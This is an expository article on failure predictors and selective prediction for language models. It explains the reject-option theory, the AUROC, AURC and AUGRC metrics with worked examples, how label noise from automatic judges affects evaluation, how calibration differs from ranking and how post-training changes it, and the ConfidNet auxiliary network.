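# Learned failure predictors for language models

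## What is a failure predictor, and how is it scored?

A failure predictor is a model that estimates whether another model's answer is wrong. To build one, researchers collect many answers from the model they care about, mark each one right or wrong, and train a second model to tell the two groups apart. The second model then scores new answers that nobody has checked. The idea predates language models and comes from character recognition and image classification, where a machine that passes doubtful cases to a person can be more useful than one that always guesses. Researchers now apply it to language models because these models state wrong answers about as fluently as right ones.

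Suppose someone asks a language model, the *base model*, what year the Suez Canal opened, and it answers "1859". Digging began that year, but the canal opened in 1869, so the answer's *correctness label* is "wrong". Assigning the label requires outside knowledge, in this case a reference answer. The failure predictor has no access to the label when it scores the answer. It uses the question, the answer and perhaps some by-products of the base model's computation to estimate the chance that the answer is wrong, say 0.65. One minus that number is a *confidence score*, though any other number that tends to be higher for right answers can be used instead. In *selective prediction*, an application compares the score with a *threshold* and, if the score is lower, withholds the answer or sends the question to a person or a stronger model. With a threshold of 0.5, it would do so here because the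 confidence is 0.35.

The cheapest confidence score comes free with the base model. An image classifier computes one raw number z_k (a "logit") for each class k, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

An image classifier's *softmax confidence* is the probability it gives to the class it picks. A language model computes the same kind of probability for each token (a word or a piece of one), with its whole vocabulary as the classes. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model writes "1859" as two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the answer gets 0.54. Each extra token multiplies in another number below one, so long answers get low probabilities even when they are good, and many researchers use the geometric mean instead (here 0.73). *A Tale of Two Error Categories*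 (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) includes both versions among the seven scores it compares. Averaging does not correct for different wordings of the same answer. An image classifier has a single output for "cat", but a language model can write "1859", "In 1859" or "It opened in 1859", and its probability is spread over all of them.

A language model passes the question through a stack of layers before it outputs any probabilities. Each layer computes a vector, called a *hidden state*, for every token, and these vectors often contain thousands of numbers. The token probabilities depend directly only on the last layer's vector at the current position, so the other vectors might carry some information about errors that the output does not. A *probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression σ(w·h + b), trained to predict some property from a hidden state h while the base model's weights stay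 fixed. A probe trained on labels of whether the model's answers are correct is a failure predictor. Probing requires access to the hidden states, so nearly all the public evidence on it comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### From the reject option to language models

The theory starts with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out how a machine can make the fewest errors for a given rejection rate when worn type and noisy devices have corrupted the characters. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the general relation between errors and rejections. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of ε. If the best answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty is 1 − p for answering and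 ε for rejecting, so the machine should answer when p is above 1 − ε and reject when it is below. For example, if the penalty for passing a question to a person is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the machine should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right.

Chow's rule requires a penalty for rejection, which often nobody can specify. Two alternatives are to maximize coverage while keeping the error rate under a limit, or to minimize the error rate while keeping coverage above a floor. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that all three problems have the same kind of solution: accept inputs whose conditional risk of error is below a cut-off, reject those above it, and, if necessary, flip a weighted coin for those exactly at it. The score therefore only has to put inputs in the same order as their true risk, and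 need not be a probability. For this reason, most of the metrics below measure only the ordering, which is a separate property from calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

The name "selective classification" comes from *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010). The paper treats the system as a pair of functions, one that classifies and one that decides whether to accept the classification, and studies the trade-off between risk and coverage. Some of its results concern systems that must never err. If the true rule belongs to a finite set of candidates, a learner can avoid all errors by accepting an input only when every candidate that fits the training data agrees on its label, and the share of rejected inputs shrinks as the training data grow. If the set is infinite, that share does not always shrink. Even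 with linear classifiers, some distributions force a learner that must never err to reject every input.

These results assume a perfect rule or true probabilities, and a neural network supplies neither. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested how well the ordinary softmax probability predicts errors. The probabilities themselves were unreliable. A digit classifier given random noise assigned a probability of 91% to some digit, and wrong predictions on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs had an average probability of 80%. Still, the probabilities were useful for ranking predictions. A randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, 87% on the harder CIFAR-100, and 82% for a simple classifier of film reviews. A separately trained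 failure predictor has to beat this baseline, which needs no extra training.

Several research communities have worked on the same task with little contact. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, pointed out that misclassification detection, selective classification and much of the work on predictive uncertainty all aim for a score that separates a classifier's failures from its successes, though each field had its own metrics and baselines. (Out-of-distribution detection is related, but its usual tests reward a method for spotting unusual inputs, whether or not the classifier gets them wrong.) For language models, papers on "hallucination detection" and "uncertainty quantification" often evaluate this same task, and *Peeking Inside LLMs* (2026), on legal classification, has a "correctness detector" that uses the language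 model's internals. A method for this task gives each answer a score, which should be high when the answer is right.

### Coverage, risk and the areas under curves

Take N answers. Let c_i be the confidence score of answer i, and let e_i be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Write 1[c_i ≥ τ] for a quantity that is 1 when the score reaches the threshold τ and 0 when it does not. Then

coverage = (1/N) · Σ 1[c_i ≥ τ]

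selective risk = Σ e_i · 1[c_i ≥ τ] / Σ 1[c_i ≥ τ]

Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Both depend on the threshold for answering. They suit an operator who has already chosen a threshold, but comparisons between methods can change with that choice, so researchers mostly report the area under a curve computed over a range of thresholds, from strict to lax.

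The most common is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted, and the area under it equals the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_right = c_wrong)

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The value stays the same if one scores the chance of failure instead and looks for wrong answers above right ones. It also ignores how common errors are, which can flatter a predictor when they are rare. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit experiment, with an error rate of 1.7%, the softmax score had an AUROC of 97%, yet the area under the precision-recall curve for catching errors was only 48%. (Precision here is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong.)

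The AURC is the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage. Sort the answers from most to least confident and let E_k be the number of wrong ones among the first k:

AURC = (1/N) · Σ_k E_k / k

Lower is better. Franc and colleagues read it as the error rate to expect if someone picks the coverage at random. The AUGRC, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, introduced, changes one thing. It divides the accepted errors by the number of all inputs, not by the number of accepted ones. That ratio, E_k / N, is the *generalised risk*, and

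AUGRC = (1/N) · Σ_k E_k / N

The generalised risk at a threshold is the chance that a question results in a silent failure, an answer that is wrong and accepted.

For example, suppose ten answers, ranked from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong.

| Answers accepted | Last one accepted | Wrong so far | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
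|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 1 | 0.333 | 0.1 |
| 4 | right | 1 | 0.250 | 0.1 |
| 5 | right | 1 | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 6 | right | 1 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | right | 1 | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | wrong | 2 | 0.250 | 0.2 |
| 9 | right | 2 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | wrong | 3 | 0.300 | 0.3 |
| Average | | | 0.187 (AURC) | 0.12 (AUGRC) |

Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 right-wrong pairs. The wrong answer in third place has two right answers above it, the one in eighth place has six and the last has seven, so 15 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71. Selective risk is 20% at half coverage and 30% at full coverage.

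Some methods retrain the base model, or add a new loss function, to get better confidence scores, and this can change which answers are wrong. If only the ninth answer changes from right to wrong, accuracy drops from 70% to 60%. But the new error is near the bottom of the confidence ranking, where it is easy to catch, so AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.83 even though the system has become worse. Jaeger and colleagues describe the problem as each method creating its own test set. AURC and AUGRC both get worse (from 0.187 to 0.208 and from 0.12 to 0.14, respectively), because they depend on the number of errors as well as their order. A probe on a frozen base model doesn't change the answers, so AUROC is a fair way to compare two probes on the same answers. Comparing AUROCs across different base models, or before and after fine-tuning, is much less reliable.

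For this reason Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main metric. Two years later Traub and colleagues, several of them from the same group, found that a few confident errors can dominate it, because they are a large fraction of the few answers accepted at the strict end of the curve. In the ten-answer example, the error in third place adds a third to the selective risk at the third cut-off, a quarter at the fourth, and so on, and accounts for 77% of the AURC. If the three errors were in sixth, seventh and eighth place instead, accuracy (70%), AUROC (0.71) and AUGRC would be the same, but the AURC would fall from 0.187 to 0.146. In AUGRC, moving an error up one place always adds the same amount to the score.

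AUGRC also has a simple relation to the two things one cares about, accuracy a and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)²

The second term is what remains when the ranking is perfect, and only a better base model can reduce it. With a = 0.7 and AUROC = 15/21, the formula gives 0.105. The 0.12 figure is higher because it averages over only ten cut-offs. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives exactly 0.105, and with thousands of answers the two figures agree. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a few confident errors had made one method score better on AURC than another, even though it had lower accuracy and a worse ranking. The images behind those errors turned out to be ambiguous or mislabelled.

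### Where the correctness labels come from

All of these formulas assume that e_i is known. That is mostly reasonable for images with class labels and for multiple-choice questions. Code can be run against tests, and some benchmarks use generated questions whose answers a program can check. Free text is harder to check. If the reference for the Suez question is "1869", an exact-match rule rejects "It opened in 1869, after ten years of digging". Looser rules count shared words. A common one, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both the answer and the reference, and the answer counts as correct if this overlap passes some cut-off. Researchers increasingly ask another language model, a "judge", whether the answer is right.

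Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation and found that 91% used automatic labels. Of those, only 23% checked the labels against human judgement. This matters because automatic labelling methods disagree with people and with each other. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 900 answers from Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B and compared automatic labels with their own. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two human annotators reached 0.81, while ROUGE-L reached between 0.35 and 0.47, even with cut-offs of 0.03 to 0.07 that had been fitted to human labels. Published work commonly uses cut-offs of 0.3 or 0.5.

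Judges did better, but how much better depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.4's κ on the Llama-3-8B answers was 0.31 when it was asked whether the reference supported everything in the answer. Its κ rose to 0.78 when it was asked whether the answer was factually correct and told that a detail missing from the reference isn't necessarily false. Under the first prompt, a judge marks down true additions such as the "ten years of digging" above. The same change raised Claude Opus 4.7's κ only from 0.71 to 0.76. Even a strong judge can therefore be unreliable with some prompts, and readers can't tell whether a paper's judge was reliable if the paper mentions only "an LLM judge".

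How much do bad labels distort the score? If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the confidence score, there is an exact answer, from Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. Let α be the share of answers labelled "right" that are really wrong, and β the share labelled "wrong" that are really right. Then

measured AUROC = (1 − α − β) · true AUROC + (α + β)/2

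Label noise pulls every AUROC toward 0.5, and even a perfect predictor cannot score above 1 − (α + β)/2. Valjakka and colleagues found that, with the first prompt, GPT-5.4 marked 110 of Llama-3-8B's right answers as wrong and one wrong answer as right. By this formula, those errors cap the AUROC at about 0.76. With the second prompt, the cap is about 0.89. A measured AUROC of 0.75 could therefore come from a mediocre predictor or from a nearly perfect one scored against noisy labels.

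For a balanced set, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives an expected AUROC shift of about (e/N) · |2A − 1| from e random label errors among N answers, where A is the true AUROC, and warns that the worst case is much larger. In the ten-answer example, one random error should move the AUROC by roughly 0.04. But if the mislabelled answer is the one with the highest confidence, the AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.50 and the AURC rises from 0.187 to 0.479. Each label matters less in real test sets because they are bigger, but errors at the top of the ranking still do the most harm.

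Label errors that depend on the confidence score are worse than purely random ones, because they can change which method wins. Under the formula, random errors shrink every method's score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) calls AUROC "noisy but unbiased" in that case, which is true of the ranking but not of the level. The paper also documents a bias shared by confidence scores and labels. Some confidence scores and some labelling rules both depend on the length of the answer, so a method can look good because it makes the same mistakes as the labels. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared detection methods' AUROCs on Mistral answers under ROUGE labels with their AUROCs under a judge's labels, and found a correlation of only 0.55.

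Ilia and Aziz's experiments, on answers from two Llama and two Qwen models, show both effects. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the best score had an AUROC of 0.92 under human labels and lost 0.11 even with good judges, while the worst score started at 0.69 and lost 0.07. Shrinkage toward 0.5 would produce that pattern, but it would not explain the result for Qwen2.5-7B, where the worst score's AUROC rose by 0.29 under poor labelling rules. With 100 answers per test, some of this rise must be chance, but random label errors do not on average raise an AUROC that is already above 0.5.

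Correcting the labels can change conclusions, especially about very strong models, because the fewer real errors a model makes, the larger the share of its apparent errors that come from wrong labels. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), people re-examined disputed items among 240 answers from the HaluEval benchmark and changed 28 labels. GPT-6's accuracy as a judge rose from 86.7% to 98.3%, and its near-tie with the competing system, JEV, became a small lead. The corrected figures are not a clean estimate either, because the audit concentrated on items where labels and judges disagreed.

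Labelling errors affect a trained failure predictor in both training and testing. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which trained its detectors on labels from GPT-5-mini, compared that judge's labels with human labels on 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The labels matched on 95.3% of the answers. The judge caught almost all the wrong answers but marked 8.5% of the right ones as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. A probe trained on such labels can learn to flag hedged answers as well as wrong ones, and a test that uses the same judge will count those flags as correct when the judge makes the same mistake.

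## Why is calibrated confidence not enough?

AUROC, AURC and AUGRC use only the order of the confidence scores. Calibration concerns their values. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should then be right. Nobody can check this for every p with a finite number of answers, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. A plot of one against the other is a *reliability diagram*. A calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by n_m, the number of answers in bin m:

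ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Take a model that is right 70% of the time, and three ways of scoring its answers:

| Confidence score | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
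| 0.95 for half the answers (95% of them right), 0.45 for the rest (45% right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 0.51 for every right answer, 0.50 for every wrong one | 0.49 | 0.24 | 1 |

The constant score comes from *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026). It is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors, because any threshold accepts either every answer or none. The score in the bottom row has the worst ECE and Brier score of the three, yet a threshold of 0.505 would remove every error. Its ECE also depends heavily on the binning, dropping to 0.19 with five bins instead of ten because 0.50 and 0.51 then fall into the same bin. The score in the middle row is also calibrated, so calibration doesn't distinguish it from the constant score. Yet it is useful, since answering only the more confident half of the questions cuts the error rate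 from 30% to 5%.

### What recalibration does to the ranking

Guo and colleagues made calibration a standard topic in deep learning by showing that newer image classifiers had become more accurate but less calibrated. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of a five-layer network was close to its accuracy, while the average confidence of a 110-layer network was far above its accuracy. One reason they gave is that a large network soon classifies nearly all its training images correctly, and can then reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. The usual remedies leave the network unchanged and fit a correction to its confidence, using labelled examples it did not train on.

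*Temperature scaling* divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Finding the best T is an easy optimization problem with one unknown, but if the classifier makes no errors on the labelled examples, the best T is zero, which makes the classifier certain of everything (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*). *Platt scaling* fits two numbers, a and b, and replaces a score s by σ(a·s + b). *Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases, with the steps chosen to minimize the squared error.

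A correction that applies a strictly increasing function g to the confidence score does not help separate right answers from wrong ones, because g(c_right) is above g(c_wrong) exactly when c_right is above c_wrong. The AUROC and the curve of selective risk against coverage therefore stay the same, and only the threshold for each point on the curve changes. Platt scaling of a single score with a positive a is such a function. Isotonic regression is nearly one, but its flat steps turn some differences into ties, which can move the AUROC a little.

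Temperature scaling is an exception when there are more than two classes. It never changes which class comes first for a given input, but it can change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence. If the top class leads rival j by Δ_j logits, the confidence is

c = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−Δ_j / T))

Suppose a classifier has 21 classes. On image A, the top class leads one rival by 2 logits and the other nineteen are negligible. On image B, the top class leads each of its twenty rivals by 4.5 logits. At temperature T = 1, the classifier's confidence is 0.88 on A and 0.82 on B. At T = 0.5, it is 0.982 on A and 0.998 on B. Halving the temperature squares each rival's probability relative to the top class, which shrinks B's twenty small ratios much more than A's single large one. The ranking reverses at a temperature of about 0.83. With only two classes, there is only one rival, so the image with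 the larger lead has the higher confidence at every temperature.

*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which three images, ranked by confidence, fall in a different order at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3. Such changes seem to matter little in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) derives the condition for two inputs to swap ranks and concludes that very few inputs meet it.

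### Calibration methods as failure predictors

Some calibration methods change how the model is trained, and these can affect the ranking much more. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested five of these methods on four kinds of image classifier, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ran a further check on the much larger ImageNet. One method, mixup, trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. Another, label smoothing, sets the target probability for the true class slightly below 1.

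With a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, mixup cut the ECE from 4.1% to 3.0% but also lowered the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.869. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC to 0.819. Both methods made the network less confident on images it classified correctly, so the scores of right and wrong predictions overlapped more. Focal loss, which puts less weight on examples the network already handles well, reduced the ECE most, to 1.6%, and left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.907. Temperature scaling made the ranking slightly worse, and the improvement was negligible even when Zhu and colleagues chose the temperature on the test set.

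Their conclusion that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for failure prediction needs a qualification. These methods also change which predictions are wrong, so AURC is a fairer test than AUROC. AURC also got worse with mixup on CIFAR-10 (from 0.010 to 0.015 for the 110-layer network), but on CIFAR-100 it improved slightly for three of the four classifiers because they made fewer errors. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, reported the same problem for many methods designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

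### What a token probability measures

An image classifier's softmax confidence estimates the chance that the chosen label is correct, which is the quantity needed to predict failure, whereas a language model's token probabilities estimate the chance that a particular string comes next.

Suppose a model is asked when the Suez Canal opened, and it gives a probability of 0.40 to "1869", 0.25 to "In 1869", 0.15 to "It opened in 1869" and 0.20 to "1859". Its most likely string has a probability of only 0.40, but 80% of its answers would give the right year. The geometric mean of the token probabilities isn't the probability of any event, so there is no particular reason for it to match the share of right answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that the measured confidence also depends on which tokens count as the answer.

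Adding up the probabilities of the different wordings gives 0.80 for 1869. That is the chance that a sampled answer names 1869, not the chance that 1869 is right. A model trained mostly on pages that confuse the start of digging with the opening could give 0.80 to 1859.

The two chances often agree for models that have only been pretrained. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and maths questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from families such as Qwen, Mistral and Llama. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the less accurate ones were no worse calibrated than the others.

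Their explanation starts from the cross-entropy loss that pretraining minimizes. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by moving some probability away from its most likely answers, and training should make this easy improvement. The argument holds only if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how its answers will be distributed. When it reasons step by step, it usually can't predict which answer it will reach. Pretrained models that reasoned through grade-school maths problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but the share of samples that gave it was much lower than its accuracy.

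### What post-training does to calibration

Most people use models that have also been through post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. One stage is supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining to train the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, and reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more probable. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the pretrained and fine-tuned versions were much better calibrated than the DPO version. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, which was well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning but less so after DPO or reinforcement learning on the same data. However, it used empty strings as the rejected answers in DPO for maths and trivia, so those DPO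 results may not carry over to ordinary preference data.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident in the common case where a right final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The expected reward is then the total probability of all the right responses. A model can maximise it by putting all its probability on a single right response, and the reward does not favour keeping some probability on alternatives when a question is hard. When they trained Qwen3-8B this way, its average confidence on competition maths rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

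The largest recent comparison is *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They gave about 22,000 factual questions to five pairs of open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each pair being a pretrained model and its post-trained version. Their confidence score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The table gives their results for three pairs. The last two columns, calculated from their counts, are the coverage and selective risk at a threshold of 0.95.

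| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Answers at 0.95 or above | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 55.3% | 0.018 | 6.5% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 45.6% | 0.262 | 25.1% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained | 52.3% | 0.097 | 11.1% | 3.9% |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 41.6% | 0.378 | 24.7% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, pretrained | 45.9% | 0.042 | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 37.9% | 0.400 | 31.1% | 25.6% |

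Huang and colleagues emphasize that the number of errors with a confidence of at least 0.95 rose 10- to 35-fold after post-training. Part of that increase comes from more answers passing the threshold, but the error rate among those answers also rose, by a factor of about three to ten. A system that relied on the 0.95 threshold would let through many more errors than before.

The poorly calibrated scores still had some value for ranking answers. For the post-trained Llama model, the 0.95 threshold accepts 49% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Joining that point on the ROC curve to the two ends with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.72, and the real figure is probably higher because such curves usually bulge upward. The counts aren't enough to determine whether the model ranked its answers better or worse before post-training.

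It is also unclear how much of the change comes from the training itself. Huang and colleagues attribute most of it to the models' new weights, but their control experiment suggests otherwise. When three post-trained models received the same plain prompts as the pretrained ones, without the chat format, the increase in confident errors shrank by about half for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. The post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the pretrained ones, so the weights do matter. Accuracy also fell by about ten points on this test with these prompts, which accounts for some of the higher ECE.

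The newest commercial models may behave differently, but there is little public evidence either way. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI did report calibration for the earlier GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

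Developers can also train for calibration directly. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes RLCR, a method in which the model writes a confidence estimate along with its answer and the reward depends on both. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR improved calibration but somewhat reduced accuracy. Their method rewards the reasoning and the written confidence separately. It matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning and cut Qwen3-8B's ECE on five maths benchmarks from 0.435 to 0.128. Both methods calibrate the written confidence, but the model's token probabilities can remain overconfident.

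### Why models guess

A calibrated model can still make many errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable. Writing only true statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is true, and arbitrary facts such as birthdays have no pattern to judge by. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. A model could avoid such errors by saying "I don't know" whenever it lacks the fact, but pretraining rewards matching the distribution of the training text, which such a model would no longer do.

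Post-training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages this. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth gives some credit for abstaining, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

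Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is above t. For a target of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and guessing pays only for a model with more than a 90% chance of being right. This is Chow's reject rule rewritten as an exam instruction.

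The arithmetic is sound, but it explains only why a model trained for such tests would answer instead of abstaining. It doesn't by itself explain high token probabilities, since a model could guess every time and still have perfectly calibrated probabilities. Explaining high probabilities requires something like Ma and colleagues' argument about rewards. Kalai and colleagues also assume that developers optimize for the main benchmarks, which is plausible, but they don't measure it.

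### What calibration is still for

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration, because a ranking alone doesn't show how far to trust a particular answer. They have a point when a decision depends on the stakes. Chow's rule, for instance, requires the probability that an answer is right. An operator who has only a ranking could find a suitable threshold by trial on labelled answers, but would have to repeat the search whenever the stakes changed. With calibrated probabilities, the operator can use the same predictor for questions with very different stakes.

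Calibration is also the easier property to add afterwards. If a failure predictor ranks answers well but its scores are poorly calibrated, Platt scaling or isotonic regression can turn them into usable probabilities with a modest set of labelled answers. The correction holds only for questions like those in that set, so a new kind of question may require new labels. Rescaling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if the predictor gives them the same score. The predictor then needs other information about the answers, which a second model can be trained to supply.

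## How does an auxiliary network learn a classifier's mistakes?

ConfidNet is a small neural network that reads an image classifier's internal features and outputs a confidence score. Corbière, Thome and colleagues designed it in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) because softmax confidence is the largest class probability, so it tends to be high whether the prediction is right or wrong. They proposed estimating the *true class probability* (TCP) instead, which is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. If a classifier sees a photograph of a dog and gives 0.7 to "cat" and 0.2 to "dog", the softmax confidence is 0.7 and the TCP is 0.2. When the prediction is right, the two numbers are the same.

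For a classifier with K classes, the TCP comes with two guarantees:

TCP > 1/2 ⇒ the prediction is right

TCP < 1/K ⇒ the prediction is wrong

The class probabilities add up to one, so a class with more than half of the total must have the highest probability. With K classes, the highest probability is at least 1/K, so a class with a probability below 1/K can't be the predicted one.

When the true class probability (TCP) is between 1/K and 1/2, where K is the number of classes, the prediction may be right or wrong. Suppose a classifier with four classes outputs (0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10) and the second class is correct. Its prediction, the first class, is wrong, and the TCP is 0.35. On another image it outputs (0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15) and the first class is correct, so the TCP is again 0.35 but the prediction is right. This ambiguous range runs from 0.01 to 0.5 with 100 classes and disappears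 with two. Corbière and colleagues found that the TCPs of right and wrong predictions overlapped very little on CIFAR-10. They also tried dividing the TCP by the softmax confidence, which gives exactly 1 for every right prediction and less than 1 for every error (0.875 in the first example).

Computing the true class probability (TCP) requires the correct class, which is unknown for a new image. A second network therefore has to estimate the TCP, and the guarantees don't apply to the estimate.

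### Training the confidence network

Corbière and colleagues train ConfidNet in five steps:

1. Train the classifier in the usual way, then freeze it.
2. Run it on labelled images and record the TCP of each one.
3. Attach five fully connected layers to the classifier's penultimate layer. They end in a sigmoid, so their output ĉ is between 0 and 1.
4. Train only these new layers to minimize the squared error, (1/N) · Σ (ĉ_i − TCP_i)².
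5. Copy the classifier's *encoder*, the layers that turn an image into features, and fine-tune the copy together with the new layers. The original encoder still makes the predictions, so accuracy doesn't change.

After the fourth step, ConfidNet is a probe with several layers. The fifth step gives it its own encoder, making it a separate network and roughly doubling the computation needed to process an image.

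The features could help because they contain more information than the class probabilities computed from them. Two images with different features may both get the probabilities (0.65, 0.34, 0.01). If images with features like the second image's usually belong to the class given 0.34, ConfidNet can learn to give them a lower score.

With squared-error loss, ConfidNet's best output for a group of images it can't tell apart is their average TCP. Suppose there are two such groups, and the classifier's probabilities match the true class frequencies in both. In group A, the classifier gives 0.51 to one class and 0.49 to another. In group B, it gives 0.60 to one class and 0.10 to each of four others. The average TCP is 0.51² + 0.49² = 0.50 in group A and 0.60² + 4 · 0.10² = 0.40 in group B. A perfectly trained ConfidNet would therefore rank A above B, even though the classifier is right on 51% of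 A and 60% of B. Training on a target of 1 for right and 0 for wrong would give scores of 0.51 and 0.60, the correct order for selective prediction, so that target would be the better choice with unlimited data.

The TCP worked well in practice. The table compares ConfidNet with softmax confidence and with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random units switched off and averages the outputs. AUPR-Error is the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting errors. CamVid is a set of road scenes in which the classifier labels every pixel.

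| Dataset | AUROC: softmax | AUROC: MC dropout | AUROC: ConfidNet | AUPR-Error: softmax | AUPR-Error: MC dropout | AUPR-Error: ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, one-hidden-layer network | 97.13 | 97.15 | 97.83 | 37.70 | 38.22 | 57.37 |
| SVHN house numbers | 93.20 | 92.85 | 93.44 | 48.18 | 43.87 | 50.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.53 | 92.08 | 92.12 | 45.36 | 46.40 | 49.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.67 | 86.09 | 86.28 | 71.99 | 72.59 | 73.68 |
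| CamVid | 84.42 | 84.58 | 85.02 | 48.53 | 49.35 | 50.51 |

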